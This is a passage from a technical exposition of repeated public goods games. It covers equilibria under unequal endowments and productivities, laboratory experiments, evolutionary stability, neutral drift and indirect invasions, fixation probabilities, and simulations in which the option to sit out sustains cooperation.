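If only endowments are unequal, full contribution is much harder to sustain, because the richer player saves a lot by not contributing and the poorer one can withhold little in return. If the richer player is also more productive, full contribution requires slightly less patience than under full equality and yields higher payoffs.

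Under misaligned inequality, full contribution fails the guaranteed-payoff test. Each player would get 34.8 a round, but the richer player can secure 36 by keeping everything. The players can still cooperate a good deal. If the poorer player contributes all 12, a very patient richer player would have reason to contribute up to about 32.6.

The best way to divide a fixed total depends on the goal. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, giving the more productive player 69% of the total keeps full contribution an equilibrium down to the lowest δ, about 0.17. But at δ = 0.9, the group earns the most if that player gets 92%, the largest share at which full contribution is still an equilibrium. Hübner and colleagues found this conflict between the two goals in groups of any size. In their three-player example, with productivities of 2.7, 1.5 and 1.1, simulated learners did best when the least productive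 player got nothing.

Very unequal endowments rule out full contribution but not partial contributions. Players can scale their contributions down, so as long as everyone has some endowment, whether they can sustain any contributions depends only on their productivities and patience (δ). With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, lasting defection is the only subgame perfect outcome when δ is below about 0.17, regardless of how endowments are split.

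### Contributions that change over time

Those equilibria have each player contribute the same amount in every round. Hübner and colleagues studied time-dependent strategies, which let the amounts vary, and measured the efficiency of an equilibrium as the group's total gain per unit contributed. In their main example, two players have productivities of 1.5 and 1.1, and δ is 0.9. In the most efficient equilibrium with constant contributions, the more productive player contributes 10 and the other about 5.05 in each round, for an efficiency of 0.366.

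The more productive player, say Ann, then gains about 0.28 a round, which can offset an initial loss. Suppose Ann contributes 10 alone in the first round, and Bob joins with 5.05 from the second round on. Ann loses 2.5 in the first round, and her discounted later gains exactly offset this loss. If she refused to contribute at the start, Bob would never join, so she has no reason to refuse. A larger share of the contributions now comes from the more productive player, and efficiency rises to 0.375.

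A gain of this kind is always available if one player is more productive than everyone else, and never if all are equally productive. In general, it exists exactly when

(1 + δ(m − 1)) × r_max < n,

where r_max is the highest productivity and m is the number of players who have it.

Varying the amounts can also make the players' total contributions more equal. At δ = 0.55, the same two players can't both contribute the same constant amount in equilibrium, but they can contribute equal discounted totals if the amounts change over time.

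The effect on the group's total payoff is smaller. If players can contribute only from the current round's endowment, constant contributions achieve the highest total, because any variation leaves some money unused in some rounds. If they can save at an interest rate that offsets discounting, varying contributions sometimes raises the total. With endowments of 0.2 and 0.8, the total is 1 under defection, at most 1.13 without saving, and 1.164 under a simple plan with saving.

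Time-varying contributions improve what players can get from cooperating, but they do not make cooperation possible where it was impossible before. If any equilibrium includes positive contributions, then some equilibrium has constant positive contributions.

### Linear and threshold games in the laboratory

Wang and colleagues compared the equilibria of two-player linear and threshold games in five cases: full equality, unequal endowments, unequal productivities, aligned inequality, and misaligned inequality. Using the folk theorem, they found infinitely many subgame perfect equilibria in each case. In the linear game, lasting defection is one of these equilibria in all five cases, and full contribution is one in every case except misaligned inequality.

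In their threshold game, each player receives 20 if the total contribution, weighted by productivity, reaches half of the most that the pair could produce. Two equal players can reach the threshold by contributing 12 of their 24 each, which leaves each with 32 instead of 24. This is an equilibrium even in a single round, so they don't need reciprocity to sustain it. Lasting defection is usually an equilibrium too. If the players are equal, for example, one acting alone would have to contribute all 24 to get 20. But if they have equal endowments and one is more than 1.5 times as productive as the other, the more productive player would gain by reaching the threshold alone, so lasting defection is not an equilibrium.

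Almost 1,700 students in Beijing then played these games in pairs or groups of four. Pairs played all five cases of each game, while groups of four played only full equality and the two cases in which both endowments and productivities differed. The data for three of the threshold cases came from an earlier experiment, reported in *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations* (Wang, Couto and colleagues, 2023). Partners stayed together for 20 rounds, or for 20 to 25 in the linear game, where the uncertain ending was meant to keep contributions from collapsing in the last rounds. Students in pairs played twice, with a new partner and the opposite role the second time.

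On average, the pairs kept contributing. In the linear game they contributed about 70% of their endowments under full equality, unequal productivities and aligned inequality, and about 55% under misaligned inequality. Contributions rose over time under unequal productivities and aligned inequality, and held steady in the other two treatments. Both players contributed everything in 43.5% of rounds under aligned inequality and 18.3% under misaligned inequality. Among groups of four, contributions fell over time only under full equality. These are averages, so some groups may have stopped contributing.

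Hauser and colleagues had run a similar online experiment with pairs and reported that cooperation broke down quickly under misaligned inequality. The Beijing students contributed less in that case than in the others, but they kept contributing. Either result is consistent with the theory, since both defection and substantial partial contributions are equilibria.

In the threshold games, pairs with unequal endowments often missed the threshold in the early rounds or contributed more than they needed to, apparently because they disagreed about whether a fair share meant equal amounts or equal proportions. Groups of four with unequal endowments had low success rates throughout. A group that keeps missing the threshold gets as little from the public good as a group of defectors, and its members also lose what they contributed.

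Wang and colleagues also simulated pairs who used strictly reactive strategies and could contribute any whole amount. From time to time, one player compared their strategy with a random alternative and tended to switch if the alternative would have done better over 20 rounds. The simulated players cared about money but also disliked unequal contributions, and the researchers fitted the strength of that dislike to the experiment. The simulations reproduced many of the patterns in the data. Without reciprocity, the same preferences could not account for the high contributions in the linear game.

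Under the fitted preferences, any pair of equal contributions, from nothing to everything, is an equilibrium of a single round of the linear game with equal players. Withholding one unit gains a player 0.2, but a player who dislikes unequal proportions as much as the best fit suggests would lose about 0.58 by falling one unit short of the other. Universal defection therefore still passes the first step of the test, as does full cooperation.

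## Is an equilibrium also evolutionarily stable?

A Nash equilibrium is not necessarily evolutionarily stable. No single player gains by switching strategies, but one who switches may do just as well as before. In a population where players copy one another or inherit their strategies, a new strategy that does no worse than the old one can spread by chance, so biologists use a stricter test.

### Between Nash and strict equilibrium

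Let π(A, B) be the payoff of a player who uses strategy A against one who uses B. Suppose nearly everyone uses A, a small share z of the population uses a mutant strategy B, and players meet at random in pairs. Their average payoffs are

- for A players: (1 − z)π(A, A) + zπ(A, B)
- for B players: (1 − z)π(B, A) + zπ(B, B)

When z is tiny, the first terms decide who earns more, and the second terms matter only if the first are equal. John Maynard Smith and George Price accordingly called A an evolutionarily stable strategy if, for every other strategy B, either

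1. π(A, A) > π(B, A), or
2. π(A, A) = π(B, A) and π(A, B) > π(B, B).

A strategy A is a Nash equilibrium if π(A, A) ≥ π(B, A) for every mutant B. It is a strict equilibrium if it satisfies condition 1, π(A, A) > π(B, A), against every mutant. Every strict equilibrium is therefore evolutionarily stable, and every evolutionarily stable strategy is a Nash equilibrium, but neither converse holds.

In the snowdrift game, digging half the time is evolutionarily stable but isn't a strict equilibrium, because every strategy earns 1.5 against a driver who does it. If mutants dig with some other probability y, that driver earns 2(y − ½)² more against a mutant than mutants earn against each other, so the mutants die out.

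Equalizers are Nash equilibria but are not evolutionarily stable. In the donation game with r = 1.6 (b = 0.8 and k = 0.2), every player earns 0.56 a round against an equalizer with p = 0.95 and q = 0.7, including a player who always defects. Two defectors earn 0 against each other, while the equalizer earns −0.14 against a defector. So defectors do better than equalizers whenever both are present. In simulations by Lesigang and colleagues, random mutants invaded equalizers more often than any other class of reactive equilibrium.

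A weaker requirement, neutral stability, replaces the last inequality in condition 2 with ≥. Mutants may then tie with the residents, as long as they never do better while they are rare. (In a group of n, one first compares a lone mutant with the residents. If they tie, one compares groups with two mutants, then three, and so on.)

### Why no pure strategy is stable without mistakes

A pure strategy in a repeated game includes instructions for histories that never occur when everyone uses it. A mutant that differs only in one of those instructions behaves exactly like the residents and earns the same payoff, so the strategy is not evolutionarily stable.

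An equilibrium may not be evolutionarily stable, as Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) showed in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*. A mutant who ties with the residents can gain an advantage from the presence of a second type of mutant. Suppose a population consists of tit-for-tat players who open with cooperation, with r = 1.6 and δ = 0.9. Each earns a total of 6, as does a tit-for-two-tats player, who defects only after two defections in a row. Suppose a few suspicious tit-for-tat players then appear, who open with defection and then copy the other player. A tit-for-tat player who meets one alternates endlessly between cooperation and defection and earns about 2.7, while a tit-for-two-tats player lets the first defection pass and earns 5.2. The suspicious players do badly, but as long as mutation keeps supplying a few of them, the tit-for-two-tats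 players gain on the residents.

The same trick works against any pure strategy A if players are patient enough. The second mutant opens with the move that A players don't open with. It then defects forever if the co-player replies as A would, and contributes forever if the co-player gives the opposite reply. The first mutant plays like A, except that it gives the opposite reply to this opening and defects from then on. It does as well as A players until the second mutant appears, and better after that. In the donation game, giving the opposite reply lowers the first mutant's payoff by at most k, and the second mutant's later contributions raise it by δb/(1 − δ). The trick therefore works whenever δ is above k/(b + k), which is 0.2 here.

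Joseph Farrell and Roger Ware extended the result to finite mixtures of pure strategies in 1989, and Jeffrey Lorberbaum to all strategies in 1994. *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* describes these proofs as a 15-year series that applies to long-term relationships. Randomising doesn't solve the problem, because players who randomise in equilibrium must be indifferent between two actions, so mutants who always choose one of them can do equally well against them.

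### How a population can leave defection

ALLD has such neutral mutants too. If some ALLD players switch to suspicious tit-for-tat, nobody ever contributes and everyone still earns 0. The same is true of any mutant who never contributes against an ALLD player. Such a mutant defects in the first round and keeps defecting while nobody contributes, so two of them never contribute when they play each other either. With discounting and no errors, ALLD is therefore neutrally stable but not evolutionarily stable.

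With long-run average payoffs, ALLD isn't even neutrally stable. A tit-for-tat player who opens with cooperation loses 0.2 once against an ALLD player, which leaves the tit-for-tat player's average at 0, but earns 0.6 a round against another tit-for-tat player.

Neutral mutants can spread by luck, a process called neutral drift. In a population of N players who are all equally likely to be copied, each has the same chance of being the one whose strategy everybody eventually uses. A single neutral mutant therefore takes over with probability 1/N, or 1% in a population of 100.

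Drift along the defecting edge q = 0 changes p, the chance of rewarding a contribution, and has no effect on payoffs while nobody contributes. Below p = k/b = 0.25, players who contribute lose by it. Above that value they gain. Suppose p has drifted to 0.4 and a generous tit-for-tat player arrives who forgives half of all defections. The average payoffs per round are:

| | Against a resident | Against a generous player |
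|---|---|---|
| Resident (0.4, 0) | 0 | 0.45 |
| Generous player (1, 0.5) | 0.075 | 0.6 |

The generous player does better in both columns, so selection favours generous players at every stage until they have replaced the residents.

This two-step route is an indirect invasion, in which a neutral mutant spreads by drift and allows a second mutant to invade that could not have done so alone. *Robustness against indirect invasions* (van Veelen, 2012) introduced the idea. A neutrally stable strategy is robust against indirect invasions if no chain of neutral mutants leads to a mutant with an advantage. This condition is stronger than neutral stability but weaker than evolutionary stability.

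Neutral mutants needn't take over the population before another mutant can invade. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe how suspicious tit-for-tat players can drift into a population of ALLD players. The next mutant, an initiator, contributes in the first two rounds and then copies the other player. With r = 1.6 and δ = 0.9, an initiator loses 0.38 in total against an ALLD player but earns 5.2 against a suspicious tit-for-tat player, who responds to the first contribution by contributing too. Initiators therefore do better than the rest of the population once suspicious players make up about 7% of it.

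Cooperation can also break down through drift. Players who always contribute can drift into a population of tit-for-tat players and leave it open to defectors. A defector earns 8 against someone who always contributes and 0.8 against a tit-for-tat player, so it earns more than the residents' 6 only once about 72% of the population always contributes. In this example, it takes much more drift to undermine cooperation than to undermine defection, but less drift may be enough with other mutants.

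García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, proved that for every equilibrium, there is a neutral mutant that can drift into the population and give a second mutant an advantage. The theorem requires mainly that the game continue with a high enough probability and that the one-round game involve a conflict between individual and collective interests. The setting has no errors and puts no limit on how complicated strategies can be.

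An equilibrium with some cooperation depends on a threat against defectors. A mutant that drops this threat is neutral as long as nobody defects, but a second mutant can then exploit it by defecting. If players could cooperate more than they do, a neutral mutant can be ready to reward extra contributions, which the second mutant then makes. Players must be patient in this case because the reward comes later.

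The theorem proves that these routes exist, but not that a population will find them within a reasonable time. The evidence that the routes are common enough to matter comes from simulations, including those that accompany van Veelen and Garcia's *In and Out of Equilibrium*.

In a larger group, neutral mutants can have to become more common before another strategy can invade defection. Suppose three players interact with r = 1.6 and δ = 0.9. The neutral mutants are reciprocators, who defect in the first round and then contribute whenever anyone contributed in the last round. An initiator contributes twice and then continues only if at least two members contributed in the last round. The initiator's total payoff is 4.93 if both of the others are reciprocators, 0.13 if one is, and −0.89 if neither is. Reciprocators must reach about 28% of the population before the initiator gains, compared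 with 7% in pairs, because the initiator usually needs to meet two of them at once.

Something similar can happen even when everyone knows which round is the last and full defection is the only equilibrium outcome. In *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2013), differences in how players respond to an unexpected contribution in the first round can be enough to keep a population away from full defection.

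### Mistakes can restore stability

All these arguments rely on histories that never occur, but if players make mistakes, every history occurs sooner or later. Robert Boyd, who coauthored the 1987 result, made this point in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*. He showed that if there is always some chance of a mistake, a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if it is what he called a strong perfect equilibrium against itself, meaning that after every possible history, following the strategy is the best reply to others who follow it.

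If that best reply is also the only one, condition 1 holds. A mutant strategy must differ from the residents' strategy after at least one history. Mistakes lead to that history with positive probability, and the mutant then does worse than a resident would. The mutant's average payoff against residents is therefore strictly lower.

When players occasionally make mistakes, ALLD is evolutionarily stable in the compulsory game, because contributing among ALLD players lowers a player's own payoff, whatever happened before. A suspicious tit-for-tat player among them will occasionally contribute in response to a mistaken contribution, and so earn less.

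Subgame perfection includes most of what Boyd's condition requires. It demands a best reply even after histories that should never occur, and this affects payoffs once errors produce those histories. But it allows other replies to do equally well. Strictly reactive players on the line δb(p − q) = k are in a subgame perfect equilibrium that is not evolutionarily stable, because every mutant earns as much against them as they earn against each other, with or without errors.

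Count-based strategies meet the conditions for evolutionary stability more easily. If both comparisons from the one-shot test are strict, the strategy remains the only best reply to itself when errors are rare enough. For three players with r = 1.6 and δ = 0.9, both comparisons are strict for AoN, grim trigger and ALLD, so all three are evolutionarily stable with such rare errors. Errors can therefore restore evolutionary stability, but they do so for both cooperative and defecting strategies.

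For two players, AoN is the strategy that biologists call win-stay, lose-shift. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* confirms that this strategy is evolutionarily stable if benefits are large enough relative to costs and errors are rare enough. The result depends on simultaneous moves. If players take turns and errors are possible, cooperative equilibria with one round of memory require players to randomise, and none is evolutionarily stable.

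Selection against the drifting mutants can be weak. With r = 1.6 and errors in 1% of moves, a suspicious tit-for-tat player among ALLD players earns only about 0.002 less per round than they do. In a group of three, a mutant who contributes only after both of the others have done so loses less than 0.00005 per round, because two ALLD players contribute together only if both make a mistake in the same round. In a small population, chance easily outweighs differences this small.

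AoN is better protected against players who always contribute. When an AoN player defects by mistake against one of them, their moves differ, so the AoN player keeps defecting until another mistake makes their moves match. In the long run the unconditional contributor is exploited about half the time and earns about 0.2 a round, while AoN players earn nearly 0.6 with each other. Mistakes therefore do much more to block this route out of cooperation, one of the main ones, than to block the route out of defection.

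Boyd's result also holds only if mutants are rare compared with mistakes. Suppose mutation keeps a few initiators in a population of ALLD players. A suspicious tit-for-tat player earns about 0.47 more per round against an initiator than an ALLD player does. If initiators make up more than about 0.4% of the population, this gain outweighs what the suspicious tit-for-tat player loses by rewarding mistaken contributions, and the mechanism Boyd and Lorberbaum described works again.

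A small cost of complexity can stabilise defection in much the same way. ALLD is as simple as a strategy can be, while players who are ready to reciprocate have to keep track of what others do. If this lowers their payoff even slightly, suspicious tit-for-tat players earn less than ALLD players instead of tying with them. *In and out of equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2019) found that ALLD has a uniform invasion barrier in a model with such costs, meaning that no mutant can spread without exceeding some fixed share of the population. But if the cost is very small, nearly neutral mutants can still drift past that barrier.

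### How large an invasion can a strategy resist?

Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton called tit-for-tat evolutionarily stable, but Boyd and Lorberbaum showed that no pure strategy is. In 1995, Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak pointed out that the two claims use different standards. No strategy makes every rare mutant decline, but many prevent rare mutants from increasing. Because too many strategies meet this weaker standard, Bendor and Swistak proposed comparing strategies by the size of the invasion each can resist. By that measure, conditionally cooperative strategies such as tit-for-tat rank highest when players are patient.

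The donation game shows why ALLD comes out badly. Tit-for-tat players who open with cooperation do better than ALLD players once their share exceeds

k(1 − δ)/(δ(b − k)).

With r = 1.6, the share of tit-for-tat players needed to invade ALLD is 3.7% at δ = 0.9 and 0.3% at δ = 0.99. So ALLD can be evolutionarily stable when errors are rare and still be invaded by a small group of tit-for-tat players who arrive together.

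LaPorte and Nowak weaken the definition in another direction. They call a strategy stable with probability one if a mutant drawn at random from all strictly reactive strategies earns less against the residents, with probability one, than the residents earn against each other. In the donation game, every defecting strategy with q = 0 and p below k/b meets this definition, even without errors. Neutral mutants exist, but they all lie on the edge q = 0, where a randomly drawn strategy has probability zero of landing. The definition suits a population where mutants can have any strategy. It is less reassuring where mutants closely resemble their parents or where strategies are pure, since exact ties are then common.

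### Fixation in a finite population

In a finite population, a mutant with a disadvantage may still take over by luck, and one with an advantage may disappear. The chance that a single mutant's strategy eventually replaces the residents' is its fixation probability. In the imitation process that Lesigang and colleagues use, it is

φ = 1/(1 + Σ exp[−β(Δ₁ + … + Δᵢ)]), summed over i from 1 to N − 1.

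Here Δⱼ is the mutants' average payoff minus the residents' when there are j mutants, and β measures how strongly payoffs influence whom players copy. If the payoffs are always equal, every term in the sum is 1 and φ is 1/N. Selection therefore favours a mutant if φ is above 1/N. A resident strategy is evolutionarily robust if no mutant has a φ above 1/N, so it can be robust even if some mutants are neutral.

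When β is small, φ exceeds 1/N if the sum of (N − j)Δⱼ is positive. The sum gives the most weight to the stages with few mutants, because the mutants must survive these to reach the later ones. In a large population whose members play in pairs, the sum has the same sign as the payoff difference when mutants make up one third of the population. Tit-for-tat players earn more than ALLD players once they exceed 3.7% of the population, which is below one third, so weak selection favours them even though the first tit-for-tat player earns less than the ALLD players.

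Cooperation has a similar weakness. A mutant could open with defection as a secret handshake. It then contributes in every later round if the other player also opened with defection, and otherwise keeps defecting. In a two-player game with r = 1.6 and δ = 0.9, such mutants earn more than AoN players once they make up more than about 22% of the population, which is also below one third.

The formula gives these fixation probabilities in a population of 100, where a neutral mutant has a 1% chance. Payoffs are averages per round, and players make no errors.

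| Mutant | Residents | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | ALLD | 1.7% | 4.4% | 6.4% | 0.2% |
| Secret handshake | AoN | 1.3% | 0.6% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

Whether a strategy is robust can depend on how strongly payoffs influence copying. ALLD resists tit-for-tat only under very strong selection, when the losses of the first few mutants make them much less likely to be copied. AoN resists the handshake at selection strengths of β = 1 or higher.

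Two strategies can also be compared by which is more common in the long run when mutation keeps reintroducing both. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* gives the condition for weak selection in a large, well-mixed population: the more common strategy is the one with the larger sum of payoffs against itself and against the other. The sum is 0.58 for tit-for-tat and 0.08 for ALLD. This comparison doesn't determine what happens when there are more than two strategies.

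In *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin characterised all the cooperative strategies for groups that can resist every mutant. They found that a longer memory increases the number of ways to stabilise cooperation, especially in small groups.

### Defection, all-or-none and the option to sit out

The optional game has its own candidate for a stable cooperative strategy, which Chen and colleagues call OD-TFT. Its users contribute after a round in which everyone contributed and defect after a round with a single defection. After a round in which everyone defected, they all sit out, and then they contribute again. A defector therefore gets a payoff of 0 in one round and the fixed payoff σ in another.

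Chen and colleagues looked for Nash equilibria because, they note, strategies in repeated games generally can't be evolutionarily stable. They proved that for patient players OD-TFT is an equilibrium if r is at least 3n/(2n + 1) and σ is at most (2n + 1)rc/n − 3c. With three players, c = 1 and r = 1.4, where AoN fails, σ can be up to about 0.27.

The table compares it with the two main strategies of the compulsory game, assuming that players discount the future but are patient. The entries follow from proofs or from the payoffs, except where they mention simulations.

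| Standard | ALLD, compulsory game | AoN, compulsory game | OD-TFT, optional game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Yes, for every r between 1 and n | If r is above 2n/(n + 1) | If r is high enough and σ low enough |
| Neutrally stable, no errors | Yes | Yes, under the same condition | Yes, if defecting strictly loses |
| Evolutionarily stable, no errors | No | No | No |
| Evolutionarily stable, rare errors | Yes | Yes, under the same condition | Depends on the reply to a cancelled round |
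| Evolutionarily robust | Not against tit-for-tat unless selection is very strong (pairs, r = 1.6) | Not against the handshake if selection is weak (pairs, r = 1.6) | No proof, but it is common in simulations |

The entry for OD-TFT is uncertain because the optional game cancels a round, and gives everyone σ, if only one player turns up. Suppose the group is meant to sit out and Ann turns up anyway. If the group then resumes cooperation as planned, she loses nothing, except in the rare case that someone else also turns up by mistake. The intended action is then not clearly the only best reply, so Boyd's argument doesn't apply. If the group instead sits out for another round, Ann loses by delaying cooperation. With r = 1.4 and σ = 0.1, patient players then strictly lose by any other departure too, as long as the group also repeats the round of defection whenever a member leaves it early. That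 version of OD-TFT is evolutionarily stable when errors are rare enough.

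## What happens to defection when strategies evolve?

Lasting defection is an equilibrium of every compulsory game, yet in computer simulations some populations defect almost always, some alternate between long spells of cooperation and defection, and some hardly defect at all. The outcome depends partly on which other equilibria the game has, and partly on factors that equilibrium conditions don't include, such as population size and how often new strategies appear.

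### The usual simulation

Most of these studies use a procedure that Imhof and Nowak introduced for two-player games:

1. Every player in a population, usually of 100, starts with the same strategy.
2. One player switches to a strategy drawn at random from all those available.
3. The players form random groups and play the repeated game, which gives each of the two strategies an average payoff.
4. A randomly chosen player looks at another player and copies that player's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp[−β(other's payoff − own payoff)]).
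5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until everyone again uses the same strategy, either the old one or the new one. Then the next mutant appears.

The selection strength β strongly affects step 4. If the other player earns 0.1 more, the chance of copying is 52% when β is 1 and more than 99.99% when β is 100.

Because each mutant takes over or disappears before the next one arrives, there are never more than two strategies in the population. Researchers can therefore replace steps 3 to 5 with a single random draw that uses the fixation probability, and follow a population through millions of mutants. After each draw, they record how often players with the current strategy cooperate with one another. If each mutant has a 1% chance of replacing a strategy, that strategy lasts for 100 mutants on average. If the chance is 50%, it lasts for two. The long-run cooperation rate thus depends on how often cooperative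 strategies take over and how long they last.

The table shows the main settings of three studies. Players can sit out in Chen and colleagues' game and can make a smaller contribution in Lesigang and colleagues' game.

| | Pinheiro and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Lesigang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group size | 2 to 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Strategies | Pure, count-based | Pure, count-based | Random, strictly reactive |
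| Number of strategies | 16 to 4,096 | 59,049 | Infinite |
| Return on contributions | r = 0.85n | r = 1.4 | Benefit 2.2 to 4, cost 1 |
| Population | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Selection strength β | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Error rate | 5% | 1% | None |

### Groups that must take part

Pinheiro and colleagues calculated, without random draws, the probability that each strategy would replace each of the others. From these probabilities they calculated the share of time a population spends with each strategy in the long run. They then examined how often the population's current strategy prescribes contributing after each possible number of contributors.

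In groups of every size from two to ten, players usually followed the all-or-none (AoN) pattern, contributing after rounds in which everyone or no one had contributed and defecting after all other rounds. In larger groups, responses to some intermediate numbers of contributors varied more, which Pinheiro and colleagues attribute to the larger number of mistakes in each round. With 5% errors, ten players who all intend the same action take it together only 60% of the time, so ten AoN players would intend to contribute in only about 60% of rounds.

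In groups of five, players responded to unanimous rounds in the same way for error rates of up to 20%. Their responses to other rounds changed more. When errors were between 1% and 10%, players defected most consistently after rounds with one or four contributors, which a single mistake in an otherwise unanimous round would produce. Above 10%, they began to contribute after some nearly unanimous rounds, as if they had become more tolerant.

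The equilibrium conditions correctly predicted that AoN could succeed in these games, but the parameters were very favourable to it. With r set to 0.85n, r is 8.5 for ten players, while AoN needs at least 1.82 among patient players who make no errors. A player who defects among nine AoN players saves 0.15c now and loses about 4c in the next round, even after allowing for mistakes and discounting. Another calculation, for groups of five without errors, used r values of 2, 3 and 4, all above AoN's minimum of 1.67, and cooperation was high as long as games lasted enough rounds. Chen and colleagues describe the same general pattern in compulsory games, where a population often reaches a high level of cooperation if AoN is an equilibrium, and selection favours defection otherwise.

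AoN players are not good at invading a population of defectors, however. In a group that also contains an ALLD player, AoN players contribute every other round and get no contribution from the defector. They do well only if everyone else in the group uses AoN too. Suppose groups of five play for 25 rounds on average and AoN players open with defection. In a large population, the payoffs imply that AoN players earn more than ALLD players only once their share exceeds

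- 51% if r = 4
- 68% if r = 3
- 89% if r = 2.

With r = 4 and the settings that Pinheiro and colleagues used, a single AoN player would take over a population of 100 ALLD players less than 0.1% of the time, compared with 1% for a neutral mutant. AoN probably becomes dominant by way of other strategies, for example by replacing players who have replaced defectors, which a comparison of AoN and ALLD alone would not show.

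### One round with the option to sit out

Defectors are much easier to replace in the optional game, because a player who sits out gets σ, while everyone gets 0 if all players defect.

In a game that lasts one round, nobody can respond to anyone else's behaviour, so the only pure strategies are to contribute, defect or sit out. With three players, c = 1, r = 1.4 and σ = 0.1, a population of 100 cycles among them. The last column applies the fixation formula from the previous section with β = 100.

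| Everyone currently | Mutant that can take over | Its advantage | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes | Defector | Earns about 0.54 more | Almost 100% |
| Defects | Player who sits out | Earns 0.1 instead of 0 | Almost 100% |
| Sits out | Contributor | None at first, then 0.4 instead of 0.1 when two contributors meet | About 37% |

If all mutants are equally likely, the population spends about 21% of the time contributing, 21% defecting and 58% sitting out. Chen and colleagues varied r and σ in this game and found that the cooperation rate stayed below 40%, even when r was close to 3.

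In earlier work from 2002, Christoph Hauert and colleagues studied infinitely large populations. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, everyone in such a population eventually sits out if r is below 2, and cooperation is possible only at 2 or above. When many players sit out, the remaining groups are small. In a group of two with r of at least 2, a contributor gets back at least as much as they put in, so the conflict between individual and group disappears. With r = 1.4, a player earns more by defecting even in a group of two. The cycle in the table still continues because mutants are rare, so a contributor who appears among players who sit out can take over before any defector arrives.

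Everyone sitting out is an equilibrium of this game, but it doesn't last. A single mutant who joins to contribute loses nothing, because the round is cancelled and the mutant still gets σ. If a second player happens to copy the mutant, the two sometimes meet and earn more than the rest. Universal defection isn't an equilibrium, and it disappears even faster.

### Repeated rounds with the option to sit out

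Repetition makes these short spells of cooperation last. Chen and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of the repeated optional game, each starting with ALLD and introducing 100,000 mutants, with payoffs averaged over infinitely many rounds. Sitting out became more common first, and cooperation then rose to about 94%. Populations that started with always contributing, always sitting out or random strategies reached the same outcome. In the compulsory game with the same r of 1.4, cooperation stayed low.

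Three classes of strategies accounted for the result. Players who use any of them keep contributing after full cooperation, and they respond to a single defection with two rounds of punishment:

- With OD-TFT, they all defect, then all sit out, then contribute again.
- With DO-OFT, they all sit out first and then all defect before contributing again.
- OD-TFT_C is like OD-TFT, except that players return to cooperation at once if one of them contributes while the others defect.

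The population played OD-TFT 57% of the time, DO-OFT 33% and OD-TFT_C 7%. It played one of these three more than 96% of the time, although they make up only 0.78% of all pure count-based strategies.

The equilibrium conditions help explain why these strategies did so well. With r = 1.4, AoN is not an equilibrium because its one round of punishment lowers a defector's payoff by 0.4, less than the 0.53 gained by defecting. The round of sitting out raises the loss by 0.3 to 0.7, which exceeds the gain. Among strategies that recover from mistakes, these three classes need the lowest r to be equilibria. Chen and colleagues chose a value of r at which these classes are equilibria and AoN is not, so the difference between the optional and compulsory games is especially large. They found that both games led to full cooperation above r = 1.8.

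The results were similar when players interacted in pairs. In a donation game with a benefit of 1.65 and a cost of 1, the population played OD-TFT or DO-OFT about 98% of the time. Both are equilibria of this game if the ratio of benefit to cost is at least 1.55, while AoN needs a ratio of at least 2.

### Removing strategies and removing the exit

To test whether the three classes cause cooperation or are merely common, Chen and colleagues removed them from the available strategies and reran the simulations. They then removed close variants as well. A one-step variant responds differently from the original strategy after one outcome other than full cooperation, and a two-step variant after two.

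| Strategies removed | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| None | 93.9% |
| The three classes | 71.5% |
| The three classes and the one-step variants | 40.2% |
| The three classes and all the variants | About 26% |

The equilibrium strategies account for about the last 22 percentage points of cooperation. Without them, cooperation was still far more common than in the compulsory game, largely because of variants that are not equilibria. When the three classes were available, adding these variants made little difference.

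A strategy that isn't an equilibrium can still last a long time in a simulation, because it only has to withstand most of the mutants that arise. Many of those do badly against it, even if one carefully chosen mutant would do well. The equilibrium conditions predicted which strategies would dominate the full set, but they would have been a poor guide to cooperation in the reduced set.

Chen and colleagues also switched the option to sit out on and off within the same run. The population cooperated almost fully while players had the option, quickly fell into full defection when they lost it, and quickly returned to cooperation when they got it back. This is good evidence that the option causes the difference, since r and everything else stayed the same.

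Cooperation can persist even when exit is unreliable. In another version, players who tried to leave failed with probability α and repeated their previous action instead. Cooperation declined only gradually as α rose to 0.9, and fell below 50% only when α was above 0.99.

Even an exit this weak helps when three players have all just defected and all try to leave. With α = 0.9, at least one succeeds 27% of the time, so the group waits an average of about four rounds for the first exit. Under some of the most successful strategies, all three resume contributing after one exit, while under others they wait for two. The wait also makes defection less rewarding, since the original defector gets nothing in the meantime. With α = 0.99, the average wait for the first exit is about 34 rounds. Since one of the three players defects by mistake about once in 67 rounds, the group then spends much of its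 time recovering.

A small payoff for sitting out, σ, was enough for a high level of cooperation, provided r was at least 1.4, β at least 10 and the error rate at most 1%. A large σ reduced cooperation because players preferred the safe payoff to the risk of contributing. It also makes the punishment milder, since at r = 1.4 a defector loses only 0.4 − σ in a round of sitting out.

Chen and colleagues then gave players two ways to sit out, which had the same payoff but counted as different actions. This lets a group extend its punishment to three rounds while remembering only one round. Cooperation rose markedly at r = 1.2 and r = 1.3. The payoffs at σ = 0.1 compare as follows:

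| r | Gain from defecting | Loss with one way to sit out | Loss with two ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 1.3 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 1.4 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The second way makes the punishment sufficient at r = 1.3, so the equilibrium condition explains the improvement there. At r = 1.2 the loss from punishment is still smaller than the gain from defecting, so the additional cooperation must come from strategies that recover from mistakes without being equilibria, or from equilibria that last only until someone makes a mistake.

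### Which equilibria become common?

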